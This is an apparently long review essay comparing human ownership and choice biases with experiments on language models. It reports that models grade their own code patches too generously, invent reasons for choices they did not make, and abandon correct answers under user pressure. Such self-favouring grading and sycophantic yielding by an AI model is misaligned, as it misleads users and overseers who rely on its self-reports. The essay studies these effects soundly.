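Experimenters in Zurich looked for the gap among people who clearly understood the rules. Their participants first priced a card worth exactly 8.50 Swiss francs, and 98 of 139 priced it correctly. Then they priced a box of chocolates. Buyers offered 4.78 francs on average, and sellers asked 8.62. A large gap remained among those who had priced the card correctly and had also correctly worked out, on their first attempt, what they would receive at every possible price.

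Knetsch had taken a similar precaution in his chocolate-and-dollars test. He first had each group price a ticket of known value, and stopped the experiment in four groups where more than a quarter of the students priced it wrong. Of the 80 students who went on, 14 had made a mistake, but 11 of them had asked too little, which would make a gap smaller.

Misunderstanding can therefore widen the gap between selling and buying prices, but the gap can also appear without it. Ericson and Fuster still consider loss aversion the leading explanation, though they accept that some changes in procedure make the effect disappear. They rightly don't treat the effect as a fixed quantity. Selling prices in these experiments are commonly twice the buying prices, but that ratio isn't a fixed human standard for measuring a machine.

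### Things people have made

Makers usually own what they make, so some of the value they put on it may come from ownership alone. In the study that gave the IKEA effect its name, Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some people assemble a plain storage box and others inspect one already assembled. The builders bid $0.78 on average to take the box home, and the others bid $0.48. Other participants folded paper cranes and frogs and bid about 23 cents for their own work, while people who hadn't made it bid 5 cents. The same outside bidders offered 27 cents for origami folded by experts, so the amateurs valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued the experts' work.

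Norton and colleagues base their claim that the labour has to succeed partly on two further tests. In the first, builders whom the experimenters stopped two steps before the end bid $0.59 for the box, while those who finished it bid $1.46. Part of that difference may arise because an unfinished box is a worse product. The second test, with Lego sets, is stronger evidence, because people who built a set and then took it apart had the same bricks they started with. They no longer valued the set more highly for having built it. So effort was not enough, even though these people had once finished the set. Norton and colleagues suggest that a successful result makes people feel competent, and that this feeling disappears if they fail or see their work undone.

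Later results support the effect more than this explanation. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) again found that people valued a product more when they had made it themselves. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) found that the effect appeared in children at about age five. Among five- and six-year-olds, more effort did not strengthen the effect, and owning the object could not explain it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children of this age begin to connect what they make with their idea of themselves.

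Christopher Buccafusco and Christopher Sprigman compared people who make a thing with people who only own it. They had art students paint pictures for a contest with a $100 prize, and set up a market in each painting's chance of winning. Painters asked about $75 on average for that chance. People who owned a painting that someone else had made asked about $41, and buyers offered about $18. Owners asked roughly twice what buyers offered, much as in the mug markets, and painters asked nearly twice what owners did.

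A painter who cared only about the money would have to think she had about a 75% chance of winning to ask that much, and most of the painters must have been wrong if they thought so. Some may have wanted the honour of winning, or been unwilling to let a stranger profit from their work. But the simplest explanation is that they were overconfident about the quality of their work. Unlike the other explanations, this one involves a judgment about quality, which an independent panel can show to be wrong. The pen owners could ask more for their pens without thinking the pens were any good.

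### What an overvaluer must have

Loss aversion requires a starting point and a stronger response to falling below it than to rising above it. Under the formula, the response has to affect the choice, but it doesn't have to be felt. A prompt could supply the starting point by telling a model that it holds a mug. Experiments would have to test whether the model then gives more weight to losing the mug than to gaining it.

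Attachment can add to an object's value only for something with a self, or at least a lasting sense of what belongs to it. The IKEA effect requires this too, if Marsh and colleagues' suggested reading of the children's results is right. Norton and colleagues' account requires a sense of having succeeded. A model in a fresh context has no record of having made anything, so neither account can apply to it there unless it can recognise its own work.

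Query theory requires much less. It needs only a process that produces reasons one after another, in which early reasons make later ones less likely to come up. A language model that writes out its reasons before naming a price does produce them in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context. The explanation based on fear of a bad deal needs only knowledge of the going price and a reluctance to accept less. The explanation based on misunderstanding could also apply, because a model trained on many negotiations in which sellers ask high could repeat that habit without owning, wanting or fearing to lose anything.

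A painter can be overconfident in her own work just by misjudging its quality in her favour. She may judge the painting by the same standards she used to make it, and so overlook the faults she missed while painting. She would also overlook those faults in a stranger's painting.

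## Does a model rate an answer higher because it gave it?

An experimenter can delete a model's first answer from the context and ask again, so the model has no record of its earlier choice. This can't be done with a person, and Kumaran and colleagues built an experiment around it.

### Latitudes, with the first answer shown or hidden

The model first answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The wrong option is about 50% too high or too low. The experimenters record the answer and use token probabilities to measure the model's confidence in it.

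A second prompt then repeats the question and adds advice said to come from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (no better than a coin toss) and 100%. The experimenters invent this advice to agree with or contradict the first answer, or leave it blank. A model turn shows the model's first answer in half of the trials and reads "My answer is xx" in the other half. The model then gives a final answer, which may differ from its first.

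Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of display, advice and accuracy. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the changes followed contrary advice, after which Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Blank advice gives the purest comparison because it adds no information. With blank advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, but changed roughly one in eight hidden answers.

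These counts alone don't show that the model rated its answer more highly because it had given it. Token choice is partly random, so a model that answers twice will sometimes contradict itself by chance, and seeing its first answer might only make it more consistent. The confidence figures are better evidence. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the advice. When the advice was blank and the answer hidden, Gemma's final confidence was almost exactly what it should have been, but it was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

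Chen and Risen's objection to the old experiments on people doesn't apply here. A model's first answer does show which option it already favoured, but this is equally true whether or not the model can see that answer later, so that preference can't explain a difference between the two conditions.

The other models that could follow the advice showed the same pattern.

| Model | Changed answers: hidden minus visible, in percentage points | Gain in confidence from seeing the answer |
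|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | token probabilities unavailable |

GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, got harder questions, in which the two latitudes were closer together. Kumaran and colleagues also tried a small DeepSeek model, but it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). It evidently could not use the advice, so they did not analyse it further.

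### Other reasons to repeat an answer

A model might keep a visible answer only because it tends to copy text. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a task it could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, and planted the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not copying blindly. But it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The tendency to copy could also be stronger for latitudes, where the model has less reason to reject the answer it sees.

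Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in their context than to what they learned in training. A visible answer would then count for more than a latitude the model had learned imperfectly. To test this, the experimenters invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context too. Gemma changed 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones. Most of the effect remained, with a gap of 16 points compared with the original 19.4. The paper is inconsistent about whether this reduction was significant.

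Finally, the experimenters told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. If Gemma had favored any answer it could see, the new label should not have mattered.

This is the most direct evidence in the study that the model treats an answer differently because the answer is its own. But the new prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt included no such statement about Gemma's own answers. Gemma may have given the answer less weight because its source was of unknown quality, rather than because the answer was no longer its own. Stating the same accuracy for both sources would help separate these explanations.

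### The same answer in another turn

The closest later test of this result used a different method. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented each of the four options in multiple-choice questions both as an answer the model had given and as part of the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right.

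They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to "true" when asked if the answer was correct, by a percentage it stated, and by a phrase it picked from a scale from "very low" to "very high". Across six open models, average confidence on these measures was 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer was in the model's turn. For GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

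Every option appeared in both places, including options the model would never have picked, so its existing preferences can't explain the gap. The model also didn't have to choose an answer to become more confident in it, because the answer only had to appear in the right place. Henkel and Mather's students likewise favoured options they had never chosen, once a false reminder had convinced them that they had.

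Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answer was in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's turn. Moving an answer to the user's turn reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it. Some of the reduction may come from wording, because the question about percentages referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

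When a model states more confidence in an answer in its own turn, it may also be readier to stand by the answer without judging it more likely to be correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In most comparisons, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities generally did not. But readiness to stand by an answer can't be the whole explanation, since measures based on token probabilities also rose in both the latitude experiment and the six open models.

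One small test found no general rise in models' confidence as they elaborated on their own answers. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do this over several turns. Average confidence fell by 0.032 in Claude and barely changed in the others. With only 15 questions per model, the test could easily have missed a modest rise, and on factual and technical questions confidence started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise. The test also measured the effect of adding to an answer the model could already see, so it doesn't show whether making the answer visible changes confidence.

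Repeating an answer is poor evidence on its own that a model is biased towards its own answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) looked at 81 trivia questions that a Qwen model still got wrong when asked a second time. The model also got all 81 wrong in a fresh chat. A model that has learned something false can repeat it without seeing its earlier answer, so the comparison with hidden answers is needed.

### Moving too far in the other direction

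Gemma also gave far too much weight to contrary advice, even though a model that is overconfident in its answer should be hard to persuade. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by comparing Gemma with an ideal observer that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time contradicts it. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or the model is wrong and the adviser right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model's new confidence should be the first as a share of both:

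0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63.

The model should therefore keep its answer but become less confident. If the adviser had agreed, the same calculation would give a confidence of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90. Ideally, confidence falls by 0.17 after disagreement but rises by only 0.10 after agreement, so a model that reacts more strongly to disagreement is not necessarily making a mistake.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal after contrary advice, but only 1.10 times as far after agreement. In the example, a shift 2.58 times the ideal would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

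An average of ratios can be misleading when some of the ideal moves are tiny, so the confidence levels at which Gemma switched are a useful check. An ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
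| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest case. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, but Gemma usually deferred to it even when the model was 70% confident in its own answer.

Stubbornness and over-yielding can therefore exist in the same model and partly cancel out. After contrary advice, Gemma 3 27B's confidence was 0.34 below the ideal when its answer was hidden, but within 0.01 of it when the answer was visible. Testing only with the answer visible might suggest that the model weighed advice almost perfectly. GPT-4o over-yielded more, and its confidence was 0.25 too low even when it could see its answer.

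Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught models to defer to others, because human raters reward deference. But a simple tendency to please would presumably make models overreact to agreement as well, and these models barely did.

Some newer models still yield too readily to disagreement. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, along with the evidence needed to answer them. They then told each model that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. When they described this assistant as a specialist, all five models in the main test lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

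The models lost accuracy even though they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then abandons one in ten of those right answers, it loses nine, so it has to correct nine of its ten mistakes to break even. That means correcting wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, the model gains accuracy only when this ratio is above *a* / (1 − *a*).

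Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy and Grok-4.5 lost 4.8, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and lost no accuracy. Evidently, not all recent models over-yield. The experiment can't show whether these models favour their own answers, because it didn't compare hidden and visible first answers.

Other 2026 results are mixed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models overreacted to new data in every dataset it tested. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) finds that three identical assertions can make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence barely changes.

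*DERELAB* (2026), by contrast, reports that most models keep conclusions that new evidence should make them reconsider. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the time that new information weakened a conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer only 20.3% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues had found no such confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. The tasks may explain the difference. An adviser who disagrees about a latitude supplies another answer, whereas a model given evidence that only weakens a conclusion must work out for itself what follows.

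### Kinder words for the chosen candidate

Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) followed the human experiments on choice and memory more closely in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. Their test used choices that depend on preference, unlike questions about latitude, which have a correct answer. They had 17 models make five choices, each between two options described by good and bad features, such as "very comfortable seats" or an "unidentified rattling sound". They then asked the models which option each feature belonged to, mixing in some new features.

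People do this task from memory, but the models still had the descriptions in their context. Even so, most models attributed good features more accurately when the features belonged to the option they had chosen. The GPT models also tended to attribute bad features to the chosen option, which looks more like a general tendency to attribute features to that option than a tendency to favour it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. Most models recognised the new features as new, which the students in Mather and colleagues' study did not always do.

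Better models can avoid such errors by looking up the text, so Zhuang and colleagues designed a second task that doesn't depend on recall. One agent (a language model with a set role) chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second agent learned of the decision and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

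The experimenters ran this 50 times with each of 19 models. Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably, and all of them interpreted the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The pattern also appeared in other decisions, including ones about healthcare and public policy. In a similar task, 284 current and former university students averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a wider gap than many of the models showed. Some people justified their interpretations by appealing to their own values, but the experimenters did not see the models do this.

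Chen and Risen's objection applies to this comparison. The first agent presumably picks the candidate with the better traits. A reader who also finds that candidate better may interpret her neutral traits more favorably, even without knowing about any decision.

A change in wording gives better evidence. When the experimenters replaced "was chosen" with "was chosen by you", the chosen candidate's score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3, widening the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to perceived control, since people also defend a choice more when they feel they controlled it. But the model also learns from the added words whose decision it was, and that alone might widen the gap.

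The bias in the recall task was generally weaker in larger models of the same family and generation, but later results only partly support this. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in their main test by the probability the models assigned to "true", the larger model in each of three families had the smaller gap. For Gemma 3, the gap was 31 points in the 4B model and 16 points in the 27B model. But when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the larger Gemma and Qwen models had the wider gaps.

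### Grading one's own code

Unlike candidates, code can be checked against an outside standard, because a patch (a proposed change to a program) either passes or fails its tests. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software problems and grade how likely each patch was to be correct. They chose problems a weaker model had failed to solve so that there would be enough bad patches to detect.

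The model graded each patch in the same reply in which it wrote the patch, in its next turn, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in a user's message. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the grades separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests has a higher grade than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. Perfect grading scores 1 and random grading scores 0.5.

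The score was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The model would put about 1, 8 and 11 out of 100 such pairs in the wrong order, respectively. Failing patches gained the most when the setting changed, so the grades became less informative as well as more generous. These figures come from a single model, which the paper calls GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. The size of the effect varied among the ten models in the wider study.

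The drop appeared only when the model graded its own patches. When it graded another model's patches, it separated good from bad equally well in all three formats, with a score of 0.99. This suggests that the drop did not occur just because the prompts were worded differently and one was a worse way to ask for a grade.

The model could detect the faults in its own patches when they appeared in a user's message, so it can't have given these grades only because it was unable to see those faults. Having the model grade its patches in a fresh context is therefore an obvious remedy to try.

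### How close is the likeness?

The similarity in behaviour is well supported. Several models express more confidence in an answer, or grade a piece of code higher, when it appears as their own work, and these comparisons hold the answer or the code fixed. In humans, the bias is clearest in choices between products or people, but it also appears in judgments of fact. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon in which people watched a field of moving dots. They first said which of two ranges the dots' direction fell in, then estimated the exact direction, and the first decision biased the estimates. This task is more like the latitude questions than rating a product such as a toaster is.

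The bias appears under only partly similar conditions in people and models. Who people believe made a choice strongly affects their bias, and the same seems to be true of models. In Sharot and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings did not change when a computer openly chose the holiday, and similarly, Gemma lost its bias when the experimenters credited its answer to another model. But people can also favour an option that somebody else picked for them, if they believe it was picked in their interest. The latitude experiment didn't test whether models do this too, because the experimenters described the other model's accuracy as unknown.

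People and models may also rely on different cues. A person can learn that a choice was hers by being told so. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling a model that the work was its own had little effect compared with where the work appeared in the conversation, although a statement about authorship was enough to remove the bias in the latitude experiment.

People also value their work less when it is unfinished, as Norton and colleagues found with storage boxes. Models raised their grades most for patches that failed, but they did not know the test results, whereas people could see that their boxes were unfinished. A fair comparison would require showing the model that its patch had failed before asking it to grade some other aspect of the work, such as its design.

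## Can a model be said to have chosen, and does choosing matter to it?

A woman can choose a car, tell nobody for a week, and then report her decision when a friend asks. A model asked what it chose may not be reporting an earlier decision, because its state at any moment depends only on the text it has processed so far. If that text doesn't contain a choice, it isn't clear where else the choice could be.

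### Choosing a number in secret

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with a guessing game. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he then asked which option they had chosen, their answers covered all ten.

People's answers would vary too, but each person would have had a particular number in mind. Every game with a model had exactly the same text up to the final question, so the model was in the same state each time. If it had settled on 8 by then, it would have answered 8 in every game. The games differed only once the software picked a token for the final answer.

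The result changed when the prompt named a secret choice, such as option 8. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability. When Shkolnikov instead let the model pick an option and left its pick in the conversation, its later preference also matched that pick about 99% of the time. Without a recorded choice, a model might answer 3 when first asked, then 7, then 1. Other researchers had interpreted this kind of drift as a changing belief, but it nearly vanished when the conversation included a choice.

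So these models can keep a secret choice, but only by recording it in text. A model that reasons in writing before it replies could record a number there, and would then have made a choice if the software kept that reasoning in the context.

Researchers can also use a model's written reasoning to look for the moment of choice. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers cut this reasoning short at many points, forced the model to name a move, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible move.

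A model can settle on a move well before it says so. Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the reasoning explicitly stated the decision, the preference had almost always settled first, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

This settling was gradual. The preferred move changed six times on average before it became stable, and the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preference also depended on the written text. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move tended to follow it. Shkolnikov's point applies to this method, because forcing an answer adds text and so changes the model's state. Each measurement therefore shows what the model would do if stopped there, which may not be a commitment it already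 held.

### Essays for and against Putin

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether choosing an act freely matters to people. Suppose a student opposes a new ring road, and an experimenter wants her to write an essay in favour of it. He can order her to write it, or he can tell her that the choice is hers but that he has plenty of essays against the road and could use one in favour. If he orders her, she can explain the essay by the order. If she agrees freely, she has argued against her own view without much reason, and the theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that she will relieve the tension by coming to view the road more favourably.

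In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a similar task in 150 conversations. It wrote an essay of about 600 words favourable to Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, a hostile one in another 50, and one about the normal distribution (the bell curve) in the rest. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to take, but that they needed more essays on one side. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including how good a leader he is. The researchers instructed it to base these ratings on its broad knowledge, not on the earlier task.

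Compared with the essay on statistics, the favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.16 standard deviations and the hostile essay lowered them by 1.80. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are much larger than those in experiments on people. The comparison is misleading because the effect size, *d*, divides the shift by the variation within each group. Among people, that variation includes differences in their politics, whereas here it includes only the differences between one model's answers to the same prompt. This variation is so small that even a modest change of opinion can produce a very large *d*.

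The second study, with 900 conversations, compared this offer of a choice with a plain order, which said that GPT-4o "must" write a favourable (or hostile) essay and added "I insist". The average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the overall average, were as follows.

| Essay | GPT-4o had orders to write it | GPT-4o had an apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
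| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hostile to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile groups was 1.76 (*d* = 3.23) after an order and 2.32 (*d* = 4.18) after an apparent choice, so about three-quarters of the larger gap appeared even without a choice.

An apparent choice strengthened the effect of both the favourable and the hostile essays by a little under 0.3, measured against the essay on statistics. That baseline is needed because the choice wording also came with slightly higher ratings after the statistics essay. Without it, choice seems to have mattered less for the hostile essays. The two hostile groups differed by a *d* of only 0.25, compared with 0.98 for the favourable ones, and the smaller difference was not significant when the researchers used only the numbers GPT-4o gave and ignored its verbal ratings.

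The effect of choice might have arisen because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin on clarity, attitude to him and other qualities. Controlling for these ratings hardly reduced the effect.

### A self, or a transcript?

Lehr and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that earlier text influences later text, so a page of praise makes further praise more likely. This explains all of the first study's results and the shift after an order in the second. It doesn't obviously explain the extra shift after a choice, since the essays were of similar quality. To explain that extra shift, they propose a "functional analog" of a human sense of self. They argue that if it matters who chose, there must be a chooser, at least as a point of reference. They don't claim that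 GPT-4o is conscious or feels discomfort, and they think it is most likely mimicking people.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Mahzarin Banaji, one of the researchers, says that a machine "should not care" whether it acted under instruction or by choice, but that GPT did. In the experiment, GPT-4o's ratings depended on which prompt it received, but the prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The paper describes them as otherwise the same, yet only the prompts that gave an order contained "I insist", and only those that offered a choice mentioned that the researchers already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. A stricter test would change only the words about choosing.

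Even if those words made the difference, the effect need not have come from a sense of self. A stranger reading these conversations would probably expect a higher rating of Putin from a writer who chose to praise him when free to criticise him than from one who was told to praise him. A model that produces the most plausible continuation of a conversation could follow the same pattern. This is close to Bem's self-perception theory, in which people also infer their attitudes from what they have done. An experimenter could test this explanation by showing the finished conversations to a different model and having it predict the ratings. If its predictions also depended on whether the writer had a choice, the effect wouldn't require the rater to have written the essay.

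Both essays moved the ratings, which also fits self-perception better than dissonance. The two essays could not both have contradicted a settled opinion of Putin, and if GPT-4o had no settled opinion, neither would have caused much dissonance.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, sometimes supplying the essay in the user's message instead of having the model write it. The ratings moved towards the essay whether or not the model had written it. This happened in the chat interface, through the API, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into one message with the two speakers labelled.

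This is good evidence that most of the shift can occur without any act by the model. But Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay, not whether the writer had a choice, so their experiments don't test the main result of the second study. They also go too far when they argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in the same answer when it appears in the model's turn. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, the original team (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) repeat that they claimed only mimicry, and present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

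*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on another model, though it used different tasks. It had Gemma 2 play people in simulations of three classic experiments. One was Brehm's experiment on product ratings. In another, a character spends half an hour turning pegs on a board, and an experimenter then offers her $5 to tell the next participant that she enjoyed it. The model on its own showed no change of attitude in any of the experiments.

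The model did show the expected changes when the researchers scripted its reasoning. In the version based on dissonance theory, a series of prompts had the model list the character's attitudes and beliefs, look for a conflict between them, record that the character felt discomfort, and choose a way to resolve it. The software then stored the resolution as a memory. Versions based on self-perception also worked, after much manual adjustment. The pattern can therefore come from text alone, with "discomfort" as a line in the context. But the researchers wrote the steps that produced it, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o follows such steps unprompted. The plain model's negative result is also only weak evidence against Lehr and colleagues, since it comes from a different model playing a character in different experiments.

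### Did free choice matter to people?

Lehr and colleagues treat the influence of choice on people as well established. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) describes how, in the same period, many laboratories together repeated the essay experiment, following a design by Croyle and Cooper. People who wrote against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, but those with a high degree of choice did not differ significantly from those with little.

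Choice is central to dissonance theory, which predicts that people with more choice will feel more dissonance and so change their attitudes more (Sleegers, 2024, *When Replication Fails*). The effect of writing the essay is easier to explain without dissonance, because a person who has to think up arguments for a ring road may find some of them convincing.

A small sample is unlikely to explain the failure, since *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a planned reanalysis, uses data from 3,822 people in 18 countries. Defenders of the original finding suggest that the laboratory settings may have weakened the effect, or that people have changed since the classic experiments. Both are possible, but either would mean that the influence of choice is less reliable than textbooks imply.

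GPT-4o's shift whether or not it had a choice resembles the result of the large human study, while the extra effect of choice resembles the older literature. GPT-4o may have learned that extra effect from the older literature, which repeatedly describes people changing their minds after a free choice. Lehr and colleagues took their wording from the usual instructions in these experiments, so a model trained on accounts of them might reproduce the usual result. Yechiam and Tarabeih's argument that models copy biases from descriptions of them would apply here, though nobody has tested it on the essays.

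### Defending a choice one didn't make

Psychologists have also studied how people respond when someone misreports their choice to them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they preferred. In some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Many who missed a swap gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. This effect, called choice blindness, is weaker for moral and political attitudes, where people notice a third to a half of the changes.

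Wu tried the same trick on 50 people who were picking the better of two answers from an AI model, a task developers use to collect data for post-training. Each participant compared 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the page that asked for reasons presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

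Participants may have noticed more swaps than the study recorded, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer on the page was not the one they had chosen. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and nine who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants may also have had weak preferences, which would make their choices easier to lose track of. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

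Wu then tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models accepted it more often when their original choice differed from that of the dataset's human raters, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

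Most models therefore did far better than the people. But the models could look up their choice and reasons in the context, while the people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked.

Wu also had the models first answer with only a letter, which left no reasoning in the record. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, although Wu's summary describes the jump as a general result. It fell in one model, and six almost never accepted the false account, whether or not they had given their reasoning.

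Wu concludes that some models only compare the false account with the text of their earlier reasoning, while others reread the two answers. This may be right, but the letter of the chosen answer was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 often went along with a statement that its own previous message plainly contradicted. It may have taken the false account as a request to make a case for the other answer, as if a user had asked it to argue one side of a debate. That request would be harder to follow without comment if the model's own detailed criticism of that answer were in the context.

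Even a model that almost never forgot its choice could abandon it as soon as the user disapproved. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received the intended version of this message, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

### Changing the record itself

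None of these tests fully matches the swapped photographs, because the models' original choices stayed in view. A closer match requires altering the record, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they planted a wrong number as Gemma's earlier answer. Gemma usually rejected it, but it is easy to check whether a number is even. A false record of a preference is harder to recognise, since any of the options might have been the preferred one.

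In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open models by replacing the word "the" with another word, such as "scarf", each time a model produced it. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Every model's predictions for the following words became less certain, but fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been replaced.

Models that remarked on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B said it was trying to be playful. Another model apologised for "rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week and said what it had meant to write. These explanations resemble the reasons people give for choosing a face they didn't actually choose.

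The test was harsh, though, because the software also replaced "the" whenever the model tried to comment on the problem, and most replies became incoherent or fixated on the strange word. Slips and jokes are also much more common in ordinary writing than secret tampering, so a model that had only the text to go on would have good reason to assume a slip or a joke.

Shkolnikov found a similar pattern in explanations of a secret choice. Once an option was in the conversation, the models gave reasons that fitted it, even though it came from a random pick among tokens. When the prompt supplied both a choice and the reason for it, they gave that reason. So a model can report a reason that is in its context, but it can also make one up to fit a choice it finds there.

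A judge model's written reasons can therefore influence its verdict only if they come before it. They then become part of the text from which the model produces the verdict, and Okcu and colleagues' transplants show that such text can change a decision. Reasons written afterwards may seem to explain the verdict well without having influenced it.

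## Do models value a thing more because they own it or have invested in it?

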